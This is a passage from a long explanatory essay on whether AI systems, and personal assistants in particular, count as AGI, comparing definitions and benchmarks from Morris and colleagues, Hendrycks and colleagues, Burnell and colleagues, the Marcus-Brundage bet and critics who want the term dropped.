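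### Three areas of life, or an open-ended range

Two assistants might each handle scheduling, money and health. The first is three separate programs behind one chat window: a calendar, a budget planner and a symptom checker. The second is a language model with access to its owner's calendar, bank account and medical records. The owner might not notice any difference for weeks.

Then the owner asks whether a lease lets the landlord enter without notice, or asks for help with a speech for a sister's wedding. The first assistant has no program for either request. The second can try both and will probably produce something useful, although nobody built it specifically for leases or weddings.

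By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, the first assistant is narrow however good it is, because it can only do a fixed list of tasks. Going from three programs to three hundred would only make the list longer. Competence in scheduling, finance and health therefore can't show by itself that an assistant is general. The second assistant has a better claim because the model underneath it can handle an open-ended range of tasks, even if its owner never asks about money.

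A harness can take away much of this range. If a bank puts a general model in its app and blocks every question that isn't about banking, the model is still general but the customer has a narrow product. Tools also matter, because an assistant can usually advise on far more than it can act on. That gap is much smaller for OpenAI's dots than for a chatbot.

### Who moved the goalposts?

Defenders of the label often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, and skeptics accuse them of the same thing. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) and his coauthor, the computer scientist Ernie Davis, called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". Marcus's criteria for AGI, drawn up the year before in consultation with Goertzel and Legg, included reliability, and the models of 2023 couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers or stick to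 the rules of chess. Marcus and Davis also asked Legg, and took his reply as agreement that his Google colleagues had lowered the standard.

Their arithmetic example has dated, since an assistant can now pass a sum to a calculator, but their second argument has not. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, and people now use them to train AI. The web began as a way to share scientific papers and became a place to shop. Both turned out to have very general uses, but neither is AGI. Defenders of the label can answer that people had to find those uses and write the software for them, whereas a language model can take on a new task from a description.

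Marcus returned to the subject in 2026 with the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and the behavioral scientist Valerio Capraro, in a short reply in Nature to Chen and his co-authors and a longer version online. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) records Capraro's summary of their three complaints: people who announce AGI have changed the definition, mistaken benchmark scores for the ability to handle novelty, and ignored how a system arrives at its answers.

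Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations. The early texts partly support this. Goertzel and Pennachin made learning a condition, and Wang and Goertzel mention fundamentally new areas, so counting only the range of tasks leaves out part of the early definitions. But Legg and Hutter, whom the paper also cites, were defining intelligence in general, and neither they nor Goertzel and Pennachin said how reliable an AGI has to be. Requiring near-perfect reliability therefore adds to the early definitions.

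Critics of benchmarks complain that companies can train models for the test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research on medical AI in which models kept giving correct answers after researchers removed key information from the questions, yet became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also objects that existing benchmarks don't cover everything general intelligence needs.

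Defenders can accept much of this. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warned that a model which passes a bar exam isn't a qualified lawyer, because its training may have fitted it to that kind of question. Chen and his co-authors say no single test is decisive, and they rely on many kinds of evidence. They also regard profit as a possible result of intelligence, not part of it, so Acemoglu's figure wouldn't trouble them. Personal assistants offer some evidence from outside benchmarks, since their owners don't write requests as test questions, but usually nobody grades the answers.

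Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI proofs of open mathematical problems, partly because obscurity, more than difficulty, had kept some of those problems open. That argument is no longer convincing, because AI has since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. But proofs are better evidence of depth in one subject than of breadth.

The third complaint leads to a much older dispute over functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the Nature argument to this view. In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected inferring intelligence from behavior. He wrote that an enormous look-up table could in principle supply the right response to any typed question, and nobody would call the table intelligent.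 He compared the problem to judging an apple in a shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not once you know that the shop may also stock convincing fakes.

Legg and Hutter had already answered the look-up table objection by saying they "simply do not care" whether a successful agent runs on a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly reject any demand that an AGI be built in a particular way. They say that if a system passes a test without deserving to, the test needs fixing.

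The best example in the reply arguably supports both sides. In an experiment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe, people and language models judged how reliable various news sources were. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment or lower their confidence, while the models were likely to give a firm answer anyway. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the underlying processes differ. But it is also a difference in behavior, so a better test could detect it without examining those processes. It is a bad trait in an assistant that someone consults about a medical symptom or a loan.

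### Declaring the goal reached

Sloan has a second reason for saying that AGI is here, and he admits that it's strategic. As long as AGI is always a little way off, he argues, companies can keep promising utopia and asking for more money and electricity. Sloan proposes congratulating them on having built it. He imagines the industry modestly protesting that its product isn't really AGI, and himself insisting that it is and asking, "What now?" People could then judge AI as a technology already in use. He compares it to the personal computer and the internet, whose promoters largely got what they predicted without bringing about utopia.

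This is a reason to make the declaration, but it isn't evidence that the declaration is true. The declaration may also not work, because a company that accepts the AGI label can always choose another goal. By September 2026 OpenAI's president was welcoming everyone to the "AGI era", and Zuckerberg was already promising superintelligence in 2025.

Todd objects to the strategy for the same reason Sloan likes it. He calls the declaration "rhetorically deflationary" because people who hear that AGI has arrived, and see that life is much the same, may conclude that it was never a big deal. He expects much wilder changes when AI can do almost everything a person can, and wants people to be ready for them. Gordon shares that worry but made the declaration anyway in *AGI is Here*, hoping to alarm people into supporting a pause in AI development. One of his commenters feared that readers would instead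 try the models, feel underwhelmed, and ignore the next warning.

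## The case against: AGI must match human ability

Most critics of the label accept that language models are broad but deny that breadth is enough. People are the only clear example of general intelligence, so on this view an AI is AGI only when it can do roughly what people can do, about as well as people do it. Anyone who adopts that standard still has to decide which people to compare the AI with, which tasks to include, and how many failures to allow. The leading definitions differ on all three, so an assistant could come close to meeting one of them and be far from meeting another.

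### Most paid work

To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, a system must be highly autonomous and do most "economically valuable work" better than people can. Todd takes this to mean that for almost any job, an employer would rather hire the AI than a person. When he reviewed the main definitions in April 2026, he thought AI had clearly not reached that point.

Paid work has the advantage that people can observe it and put a price on it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, say the charter offers a possible yardstick, but they see two problems. Some activities that take intelligence, such as making art or reading other people's feelings, have no clear price, although they may pay indirectly when they lead to a bestseller or a good chief executive. A system might also be able to do a job that the law doesn't allow anyone to give it. They would judge a system by what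 it could do, whether or not anyone employs it.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objects more fundamentally to using economic value as the threshold for intelligence. She told Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable" contains "a value judgement". Which work counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and whatever a society chooses to reward, and the definition ranks productivity above care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning.

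Suppose a woman keeps track of her father's appointments, pills and insurance forms. Because nobody pays her, this isn't economically valuable work in the usual sense, but it would be if she hired a care manager to do it. An assistant that took over these chores would move closer to the charter's threshold only if it replaced the care manager, although its abilities would be the same in both cases. Much of what personal assistants do is unpaid work of this kind.

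Johnson's objection is strong if the charter is treated as a definition of intelligence. It is weaker if the aim is to identify AI that could disrupt the labor market, which is a large part of why Todd cares about the threshold. Even then, "most" needs explaining, because it could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid.

Kahn, citing the technology publication The Information, writes that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject any test of this kind, arguing that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

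### A scale in place of a finish line

Morris and her co-authors at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, compared nine existing definitions of AGI and proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that rates a system on breadth and performance. They graded autonomy on a separate scale. Most of the examples in the grid date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
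| 1. Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
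| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill being rated. To rate a system's written English, for example, an evaluator would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system at the 50th percentile does at least as well as half of that group. For a general system, the rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, and so rated them "Emerging AGI" overall.

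Under this rating system, Siri has a higher performance level than ChatGPT because Siri only had to do well at a short list of tasks, while ChatGPT was rated on most of what people do with their minds.

The grid also shows that the dispute is partly about which row should be called AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which rests on breadth, at Emerging AGI. They consider Competent AGI the best match for most other definitions, and they place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. Two people could therefore agree with every entry in the grid and still disagree about whether ChatGPT is AGI. Todd, who draws the line at the human level, notes that even the paper's 2025 revision rated no system above Emerging AGI.

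"Competent AGI" is a higher standard than it sounds. An AI would have to match the median tax preparer, the median nurse and the median translator at their own specialties, which no one person could do. Defenders of the label can fairly object to holding AI to such a standard. Todd replies that comparing AI with randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers don't hire randomly chosen people for most jobs.

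Morris and colleagues also do not settle how many tasks a system may fail. They expect the required share of successes to be very high, though probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. Yet they also write that to show a system has not reached a given level, one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. Taken literally, this means a handful of failures would disqualify a system that succeeds at nearly everything else. They chose not to write the benchmark that would resolve this because they thought the job too complex and wanted a wider range of people involved.

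Other researchers have criticized the grid's construction. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that "narrow" and "general" are too crude, and they proposed five levels of generality instead. This matters for assistants because a program that can only set timers and one that can handle all of its owner's banking, insurance and taxes might both go in the narrow column. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the grid's explicit treatment of breadth and autonomy, but finds no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Whoever maintains the grid could therefore change the requirements at will.

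### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and more than 30 co-authors tried to supply the missing list of tasks. The co-authors included Gary Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The group defines AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's.

To measure whether an AI matches human ability, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and made each worth 10 points. Psychologists built this model of human intelligence from a century of mental testing. When many people take many different tests, some scores tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists find these clusters with a statistical method called factor analysis and treat each one as an ability.

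| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored four out of ten for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it. It got both points for text, which covers tasks like putting a few made-up words in alphabetical order. It got neither of the two points for sound, where one sample task is to judge whether two sequences of notes are the same. It earned one of the four points for images and video and one of the two for combining different senses.

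A score of 100 means AGI by this measure, and GPT-5 scored 57. Some of the missing 43 points would matter little to someone who wants help with a diary. Sound, vision and speed account for 17 of the 43. The speed tasks include reacting quickly to a signal and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and an assistant could be excellent at its job without being quick with a mouse.

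GPT-5, however, scored zero on long-term memory storage. Several of the sample questions for this ability are requests that a personal assistant could get. One asks for an address that the user mentioned earlier that day, another for the household's grocery list, and a third for a balance sheet in the format that the user discussed that week.

An assistant with a store of notes outside the model could pass at least some of these tests. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". They think looking things up in a database can't replace a memory that absorbs experience, and that giving the model huge amounts of text at once becomes too expensive and unwieldy for tasks that run for weeks. Someone rating a personal assistant would have to decide whether the notes count as part of its mind. Todd expected that a later model, GPT-5.4, would score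 higher than GPT-5 if it had a good harness, especially on memory, but he doubted that it would get full marks on every ability. He also guessed that even 100% might not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

Adding up the ten scores can hide a missing ability. An AI with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet Hendrycks and colleagues describe such a system as suffering from "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding the scores at all, because a strength in one area can then make up for the complete absence of another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's single zero would reduce its overall score to zero.

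Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the tax preparer, nurse and translator problem. They say they are testing what well-educated individuals can often do, not the combined knowledge of all of them. But they concede that a perfect score would require mastering everything on the list. A college degree doesn't guarantee that, so many well-educated adults would score below 100%.

The 57% figure is also old. It is the score for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A year later, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Critics can use the framework to ask what GPT-6 Astra lacks, but they can't cite GPT-5's score as evidence about the newer model.

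### Testing an assistant together with its tools

In March 2026 a team at Google DeepMind, again including Legg, published another list of ten. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, start with eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
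- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

They then add problem solving and social cognition, each of which draws on several of the others. Speed is not one of the ten, but they would measure it for each of them, because an assistant that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using unpublished questions so that it can't have seen the answers in training. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system beats in each faculty, which produces a profile with no overall score.

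For an assistant, the most important difference between Burnell and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues is in what they count as the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that the same model would then seem more intelligent with a better harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. If the system can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. They suggest deciding such cases test by test and giving the human volunteers the same tools. An assistant could then use its notes and calendar, but the people it was compared with would have a notebook and a calendar too.

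The DeepMind researchers write that a system which lags behind people in even one of ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. Kahn describes them as suggesting that an AI would need to match the median person in all ten to count as AGI, but they are more cautious than that. They say such a system would be "likely to perform well in many real-world contexts", but never that it would be AGI. They would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system that reached the 99th percentile in all ten.

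Reaching the median on all ten scores is harder than it sounds. If people's scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (a half multiplied by itself ten times) would be in the upper half on all of them. The true share would be larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but most adults would probably still fall below the median on at least one. On a strict reading, they too would lack the generality of human intelligence.

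Critics can reply that a person who is slightly below average at paying attention can still hold down a job and raise a family, whereas a system that retains nothing from yesterday has a much larger gap. The case against the label is therefore more convincing when it relies on near-total gaps than on scores below the human median. Burnell and colleagues don't report whether any real system has such gaps, since the three profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They say good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. According to Kahn, DeepMind offered outsiders $200,000 in prizes to help write new ones.

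### What critics say today's AI can't do

Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, responded to OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra. "I'd be amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities," he told Information Age. He was sure that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. This is a good standard in one respect, because AI doesn't have to be superhuman to match a child. But Walsh was making a prediction and gave no examples. He also doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because "general" covers too much.

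Todd did give examples in April. He thought AI was already superhuman at reading and recalling text, and expert at coding tasks that take several hours. He judged it worse than almost everyone at four kinds of thing:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- finding its way around visually, which included some simple websites
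- dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, for instance while running a vending machine
- learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how confident to be

People might well want three of the four from an assistant. They could not safely hand a bathroom renovation to a system that loses track after two days, or a negotiation with a landlord to one that is easy to scam. These examples are more persuasive than a low percentage because anyone can see why they matter.

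The items on Todd's list also date quickly. He was writing about models that came before Astra, which is sold mainly on its ability to operate a computer. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), published in October, he scored his predictions from March 2025 and found that he had underestimated the pace of progress. That is a good reason to recheck each item before relying on it, though it doesn't refute his April verdict.

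Legg and Hassabis, the two best-known figures at Google DeepMind, also continued to place AGI in the future. Thirteen days after Astra's release, they launched a platform for essays on AGI with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg considered it premature to say that AGI had arrived. In their opening essay, the founders define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They concede that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but "expect those gaps to be closed soon". In October, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

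Legg and Hassabis work for one of OpenAI's main competitors, so they have little incentive to agree that OpenAI reached AGI first. But Legg began setting out standards for machine intelligence long before OpenAI existed, and neither man was dismissing the technology, since they differed from Brockman by only a few years on when AGI would arrive.

People who say AGI must match human ability don't all set the same threshold. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's scale. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, up to composing symphonies and devising new scientific theories, and superintelligence lies beyond that. An assistant might reach minimal AGI years before full AGI. Demis Hassabis's "Einstein Test" belongs near the top of the scale. He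 would train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

### When the test asks for a genius

Gary Marcus's best-known requirements for AGI come from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and agreed that a separate custom-built system for each task wouldn't count.

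By their own description, the list has three grades of difficulty:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; do the same for a novel; write short biographies without making things up; learn the basics of almost any video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
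- **The most proficient humans:** write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel; turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

A reader of the original post objected that the book, the screenplay and the discovery are tests for superintelligence. Forrester later made a similar complaint. Marcus called Huang's September announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", but Forrester accused Marcus of changing the standard himself. He had helped to write a definition based on a well-educated adult, then pointed people to a list that few such adults could complete.

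The arithmetic supports the objection, because an AI as capable as a good lawyer who is also a good programmer would fail. If it managed all the tasks for ordinary adults and both of the expert ones, it would have six, and Brundage would lose. To reach eight, it would need at least two from the hardest group. Only one of those could be the conversion of proofs, so it would also have to produce at least one book, screenplay or discovery of prize-winning quality.

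Whether that amounts to superintelligence depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues reserve the word for AI that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, so matching a Nobel laureate at physics would not qualify. On Legg's scale, it would be part of full AGI. But no physics laureate also writes Oscar-worthy screenplays, so a system that did everything on the list would have a range no person has ever had.

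Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, not that an AI which fails isn't AGI. They took the tasks from two earlier essays, which set criteria both for AGI and for intelligence equal to that of leading humans. The list is a sensible way to settle an argument between an optimist and a skeptic, because success would be hard to explain away, but it is less suitable as a minimum requirement for AGI. Critics who want to show that present systems fall short would do better with Walsh's example of the eight-year-old or Todd's example of the bathroom.

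### One assistant, eight standards

Suppose an assistant keeps its owner's calendar without a mistake, drafts a correct tax return, and answers a question about symptoms as well as a good nurse. Nobody has seen it do anything else. The table lists what would have to be true for the assistant to pass each test.

| Standard | What would have to be true | What the three jobs show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | It is highly autonomous and outperforms people at most paid work | Skill at parts of three occupations |
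| Emerging AGI, Morris and colleagues | It does at least as well as an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills | Three tasks well above the required level, but no evidence of range |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | It matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Three successes on a very long list that nobody has written down |
| *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues | It gets full marks for all ten abilities, including hearing, vision, speed and retaining new information | Some evidence on knowledge, reading, writing, arithmetic and planning |
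| The 2026 taxonomy, Burnell and colleagues | It at least matches the median adult in all ten faculties, with the same tools on both sides; this would keep it in contention without settling the matter | Only indirect evidence, because each faculty needs its own tests |
| Legg's minimal AGI | It can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | Three such tasks, or fewer if most people can't do their own taxes |
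| Hassabis's AGI | It has the full range of human cognitive abilities, perhaps including the ability to discover general relativity | Very little |
| The wager of Marcus and Brundage | It can do eight of the ten tasks, at least one of them a book, screenplay or discovery of prize-winning quality | Nothing, since none of the three jobs is on the list |

On the available evidence, the assistant passes none of these tests, even though it has perfectly done everything its owner asked. An owner who only wants help with a calendar, taxes and an occasional skin rash may never find out what else it can do.

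An assistant's performance can be hard to grade even on a single job. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, but it isn't obvious which skill someone needs to answer a question about symptoms. If it is medical judgment, the comparison group is doctors and nurses. If it is looking up reliable advice and explaining it clearly, the group includes a large share of adults. With the same answer, the assistant could rate as Competent (50th percentile) against the first group and Exceptional (99th percentile) against the second.

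## The case for dropping the word

The same answer about symptoms can rank at the 50th percentile or the 99th, depending on whom an evaluator compares it with. That makes it tempting to stop asking whether the assistant is AGI, and several critics recommend stopping, for different reasons. Rebecca Johnson, the Sydney evaluation expert, doubts that anyone can measure AGI. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think little would follow even if someone could. Sixteen researchers who published a joint paper in 2025 think the pursuit of AGI makes AI research worse. A reader can accept any one of these objections without the others. Sloan also wants to end the argument, but by declaring AGI achieved.

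### Nothing stable to measure

"AGI has a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem," Johnson told Information Age after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Any test needs a construct, meaning the quality it is supposed to measure, and she thinks nobody has defined AGI stably enough to provide one. Researchers can fix a flawed benchmark with harder questions or more human volunteers, but in her view that would not supply the missing definition.

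OpenAI's looser definition, for example, is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". She asks which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions, and with which tools and memory. The last question matters a great deal for a personal assistant, which can't remember its owner's address without its notes.

Astra's launch also gave her an example. Brockman announced that ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI with people, was "now saturated", meaning that Astra had left little room for a higher score. The foundation that runs the benchmark called Astra "meaningful progress" but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI, so even a near-perfect score didn't settle the question for the foundation.

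Johnson concludes that Astra hasn't achieved AGI, but her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that Brockman can't back up his claim. If there is no stable definition of AGI, "Astra is not AGI" is as hard to justify as "Astra is AGI".

She also overstates the case if she means that no measure exists. Hendrycks and colleagues published one that produces a numerical score. But there are several measures, they disagree, and no independent standard shows which is right. Eighteenth-century physicists had a similar problem, with thermometers but no settled theory of heat. They made progress by comparing thermometers with one another until the readings agreed well enough to be useful. Measures of AGI are far from that level of agreement. GPT-5 gets 57% if its ten ability scores are added and zero if they are multiplied.

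### No day on which everything changes

*AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes an argument that would hold even if AGI were perfectly defined. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing just after OpenAI released its o3 model, which some prominent commentators had described as a kind of AGI. They didn't think this was crazy. They imagined a much better version of o3 that could always find the right web page and could download and run any program it needed. Language models are mediocre at chess, but this one would be superhuman because it would download a chess engine. They wrote that it might well meet some definitions of AGI but would still probably fail badly at many real-world tasks.

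Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could miss the explosion and the bomb changed the world at once. They don't expect AGI to be as unmistakable or to have such immediate effects. People already disagree about whether they have seen it, and its effects on the economy will depend on what the two call diffusion, the slow spread of a technology into ordinary use. Companies have to turn a model into products, workers have to learn to use them, firms have to reorganize, and governments have to write rules. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual economic growth averaged less than 3%.

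This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor think every kind of definition fails. Some definitions, like the one in OpenAI's charter, depend on what AI does to the world. But whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they shouldn't and won't, so the definition describes society as much as the AI. Other definitions depend on what goes on inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, and nobody can observe that reliably. The most common kind depends on test scores, which encourages companies to build systems that are good at tests. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could call a system AGI only after its effects were clear.

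The same problem affects assistants. Suppose one can find a mistake in a medical bill and draft the appeal. It can deal with the bill if the insurer accepts appeals from software, but not if the insurer requires a phone call from the patient, even though its abilities are the same in both cases.

The forecast that adoption will take decades is the weakest part of the argument when applied to assistants. A household can start using one without retraining a workforce or reorganizing a department, and OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide about nine weeks after launch. The insurers, banks and clinics that assistants deal with may still take years to adapt.

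Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for one exception. Some effects might be sudden if AI systems could improve their own successors without limit, and they want early warning systems for that. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this kind of self-improvement, since AGI could arrive long before it or long after it. Siegler made a similar point about Astra. Earlier OpenAI models had played a significant part in supervising its training, and he thought this trend, if it accelerated, would matter far more than any declaration of AGI.

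Events so far have favored Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI won't be obvious when it comes. In May 2025 they could still write that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. By September 2026, OpenAI was demonstrating a model that booked a tennis court while it did three other jobs. Assistants had improved a great deal in those sixteen months, but there was no single day when they became general. Even Brockman no longer expected such a moment, though he once had.

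### A poor goal for research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) is more about research goals than products. It describes six "traps" that lead a field to adopt goals nobody has justified, and argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

The simplest problem with the word "AGI" is that it creates an illusion of consensus, since people who all use it assume they want the same thing. A vague goal also encourages bad science. Researchers can explore freely and then present whatever they find as if they had set out to test it, and no experiment can refute an imprecise claim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to presenting value judgments as technical choices. One of their examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which they think leaves out the question of which abilities are worth wanting.

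Money and luck can also determine which goals researchers adopt. "Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" calls this the "goal lottery" and gives two examples, the emphasis on economic value in OpenAI's charter and the pursuit of top benchmark scores. The paper also describes exclusion as a trap. Very few organizations can afford the computing power that current work toward AGI requires, and companies often talk about replacing experts in other fields without asking those experts what would be useful.

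The trap that best fits personal assistants is "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. It resembles technical debt, the programmers' term for the extra work that a shortcut in the code creates later. The paper lists eight different things that researchers have meant by "general", including the number of tasks, the variety of inputs and the ability to cope with unfamiliar data. It also cites an argument by the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which is hard to do if the product is supposed to work everywhere. An assistant advertised for every part of life has no such conditions, so its owner may be the first person to find out whether it can handle a probate form.

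Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to replace the goal of AGI with many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. For an assistant, one such goal might be to dispute a wrong bill and get the refund without disclosing the owner's medical history to the wrong company, and anyone could check whether a product did that.

"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" considers the objection that a better definition would solve the problem. It credits Morris and colleagues with separating several of the disagreements, and concedes that some version of AGI might avoid the traps it describes. But it argues that AGI appeals to people as a goal largely because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. It also argues that the words "intelligence" and "generality" will keep attracting utopian hopes and dystopian fears, however carefully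 someone defines them.

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who co-wrote the paper, was blunter in an interview with the Financial Times. She argued that the illusion of consensus lets technologists follow any path they like and call it progress toward AGI, according to Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*.

The paper is more convincing about the confusion around AGI than about what should replace it as a goal. If the field must have one overarching goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is even vaguer than AGI, and hardly anyone would say they oppose it. OpenAI already promises to benefit all of humanity. The paper also gives many examples of bad practice but doesn't compare research that aimed at AGI with research that didn't, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from the goal.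 Benchmark chasing is common in parts of machine learning where nobody mentions AGI. And a company that set out to build AGI did produce ChatGPT and dots. A more specific goal might have produced more reliable assistants sooner, but there is no way to test that.

### A "marketing term" and a "spiritual concept"

OpenAI's leaders have begun to sound a little like their critics. Shortly before the launch of Astra, Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast. He also said that declaring AGI wouldn't matter. According to Information Age, he said people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI.

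Johnson and the other critics want people to use more precise terms, whereas Altman was replacing one undefined word with a grander one. He also hadn't stopped using the old word. That June he had promised everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. The "mission" part is literally true, since the company describes its current mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, according to Fortune (2026), and it could hardly drop the word without changing its mission again. A mission can inspire people even if nobody can tell when it has been accomplished. But if AGI is a spiritual concept, "Welcome to the AGI era" is closer to a slogan than to a claim that someone could check.

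Siegler thought AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one, and he saw why a company would do that. He still found the declaration disappointing. He thought it was flippant, undercut impressive work, and would make people expect the world to change overnight. He joked that his computer, AGI or not, still couldn't arrange his mother's ride back from the airport.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

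In the same answer, Brockman said the word "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. It had been for almost seven years, and the history of that trigger is the best available evidence on whether anyone can put the word to practical use.

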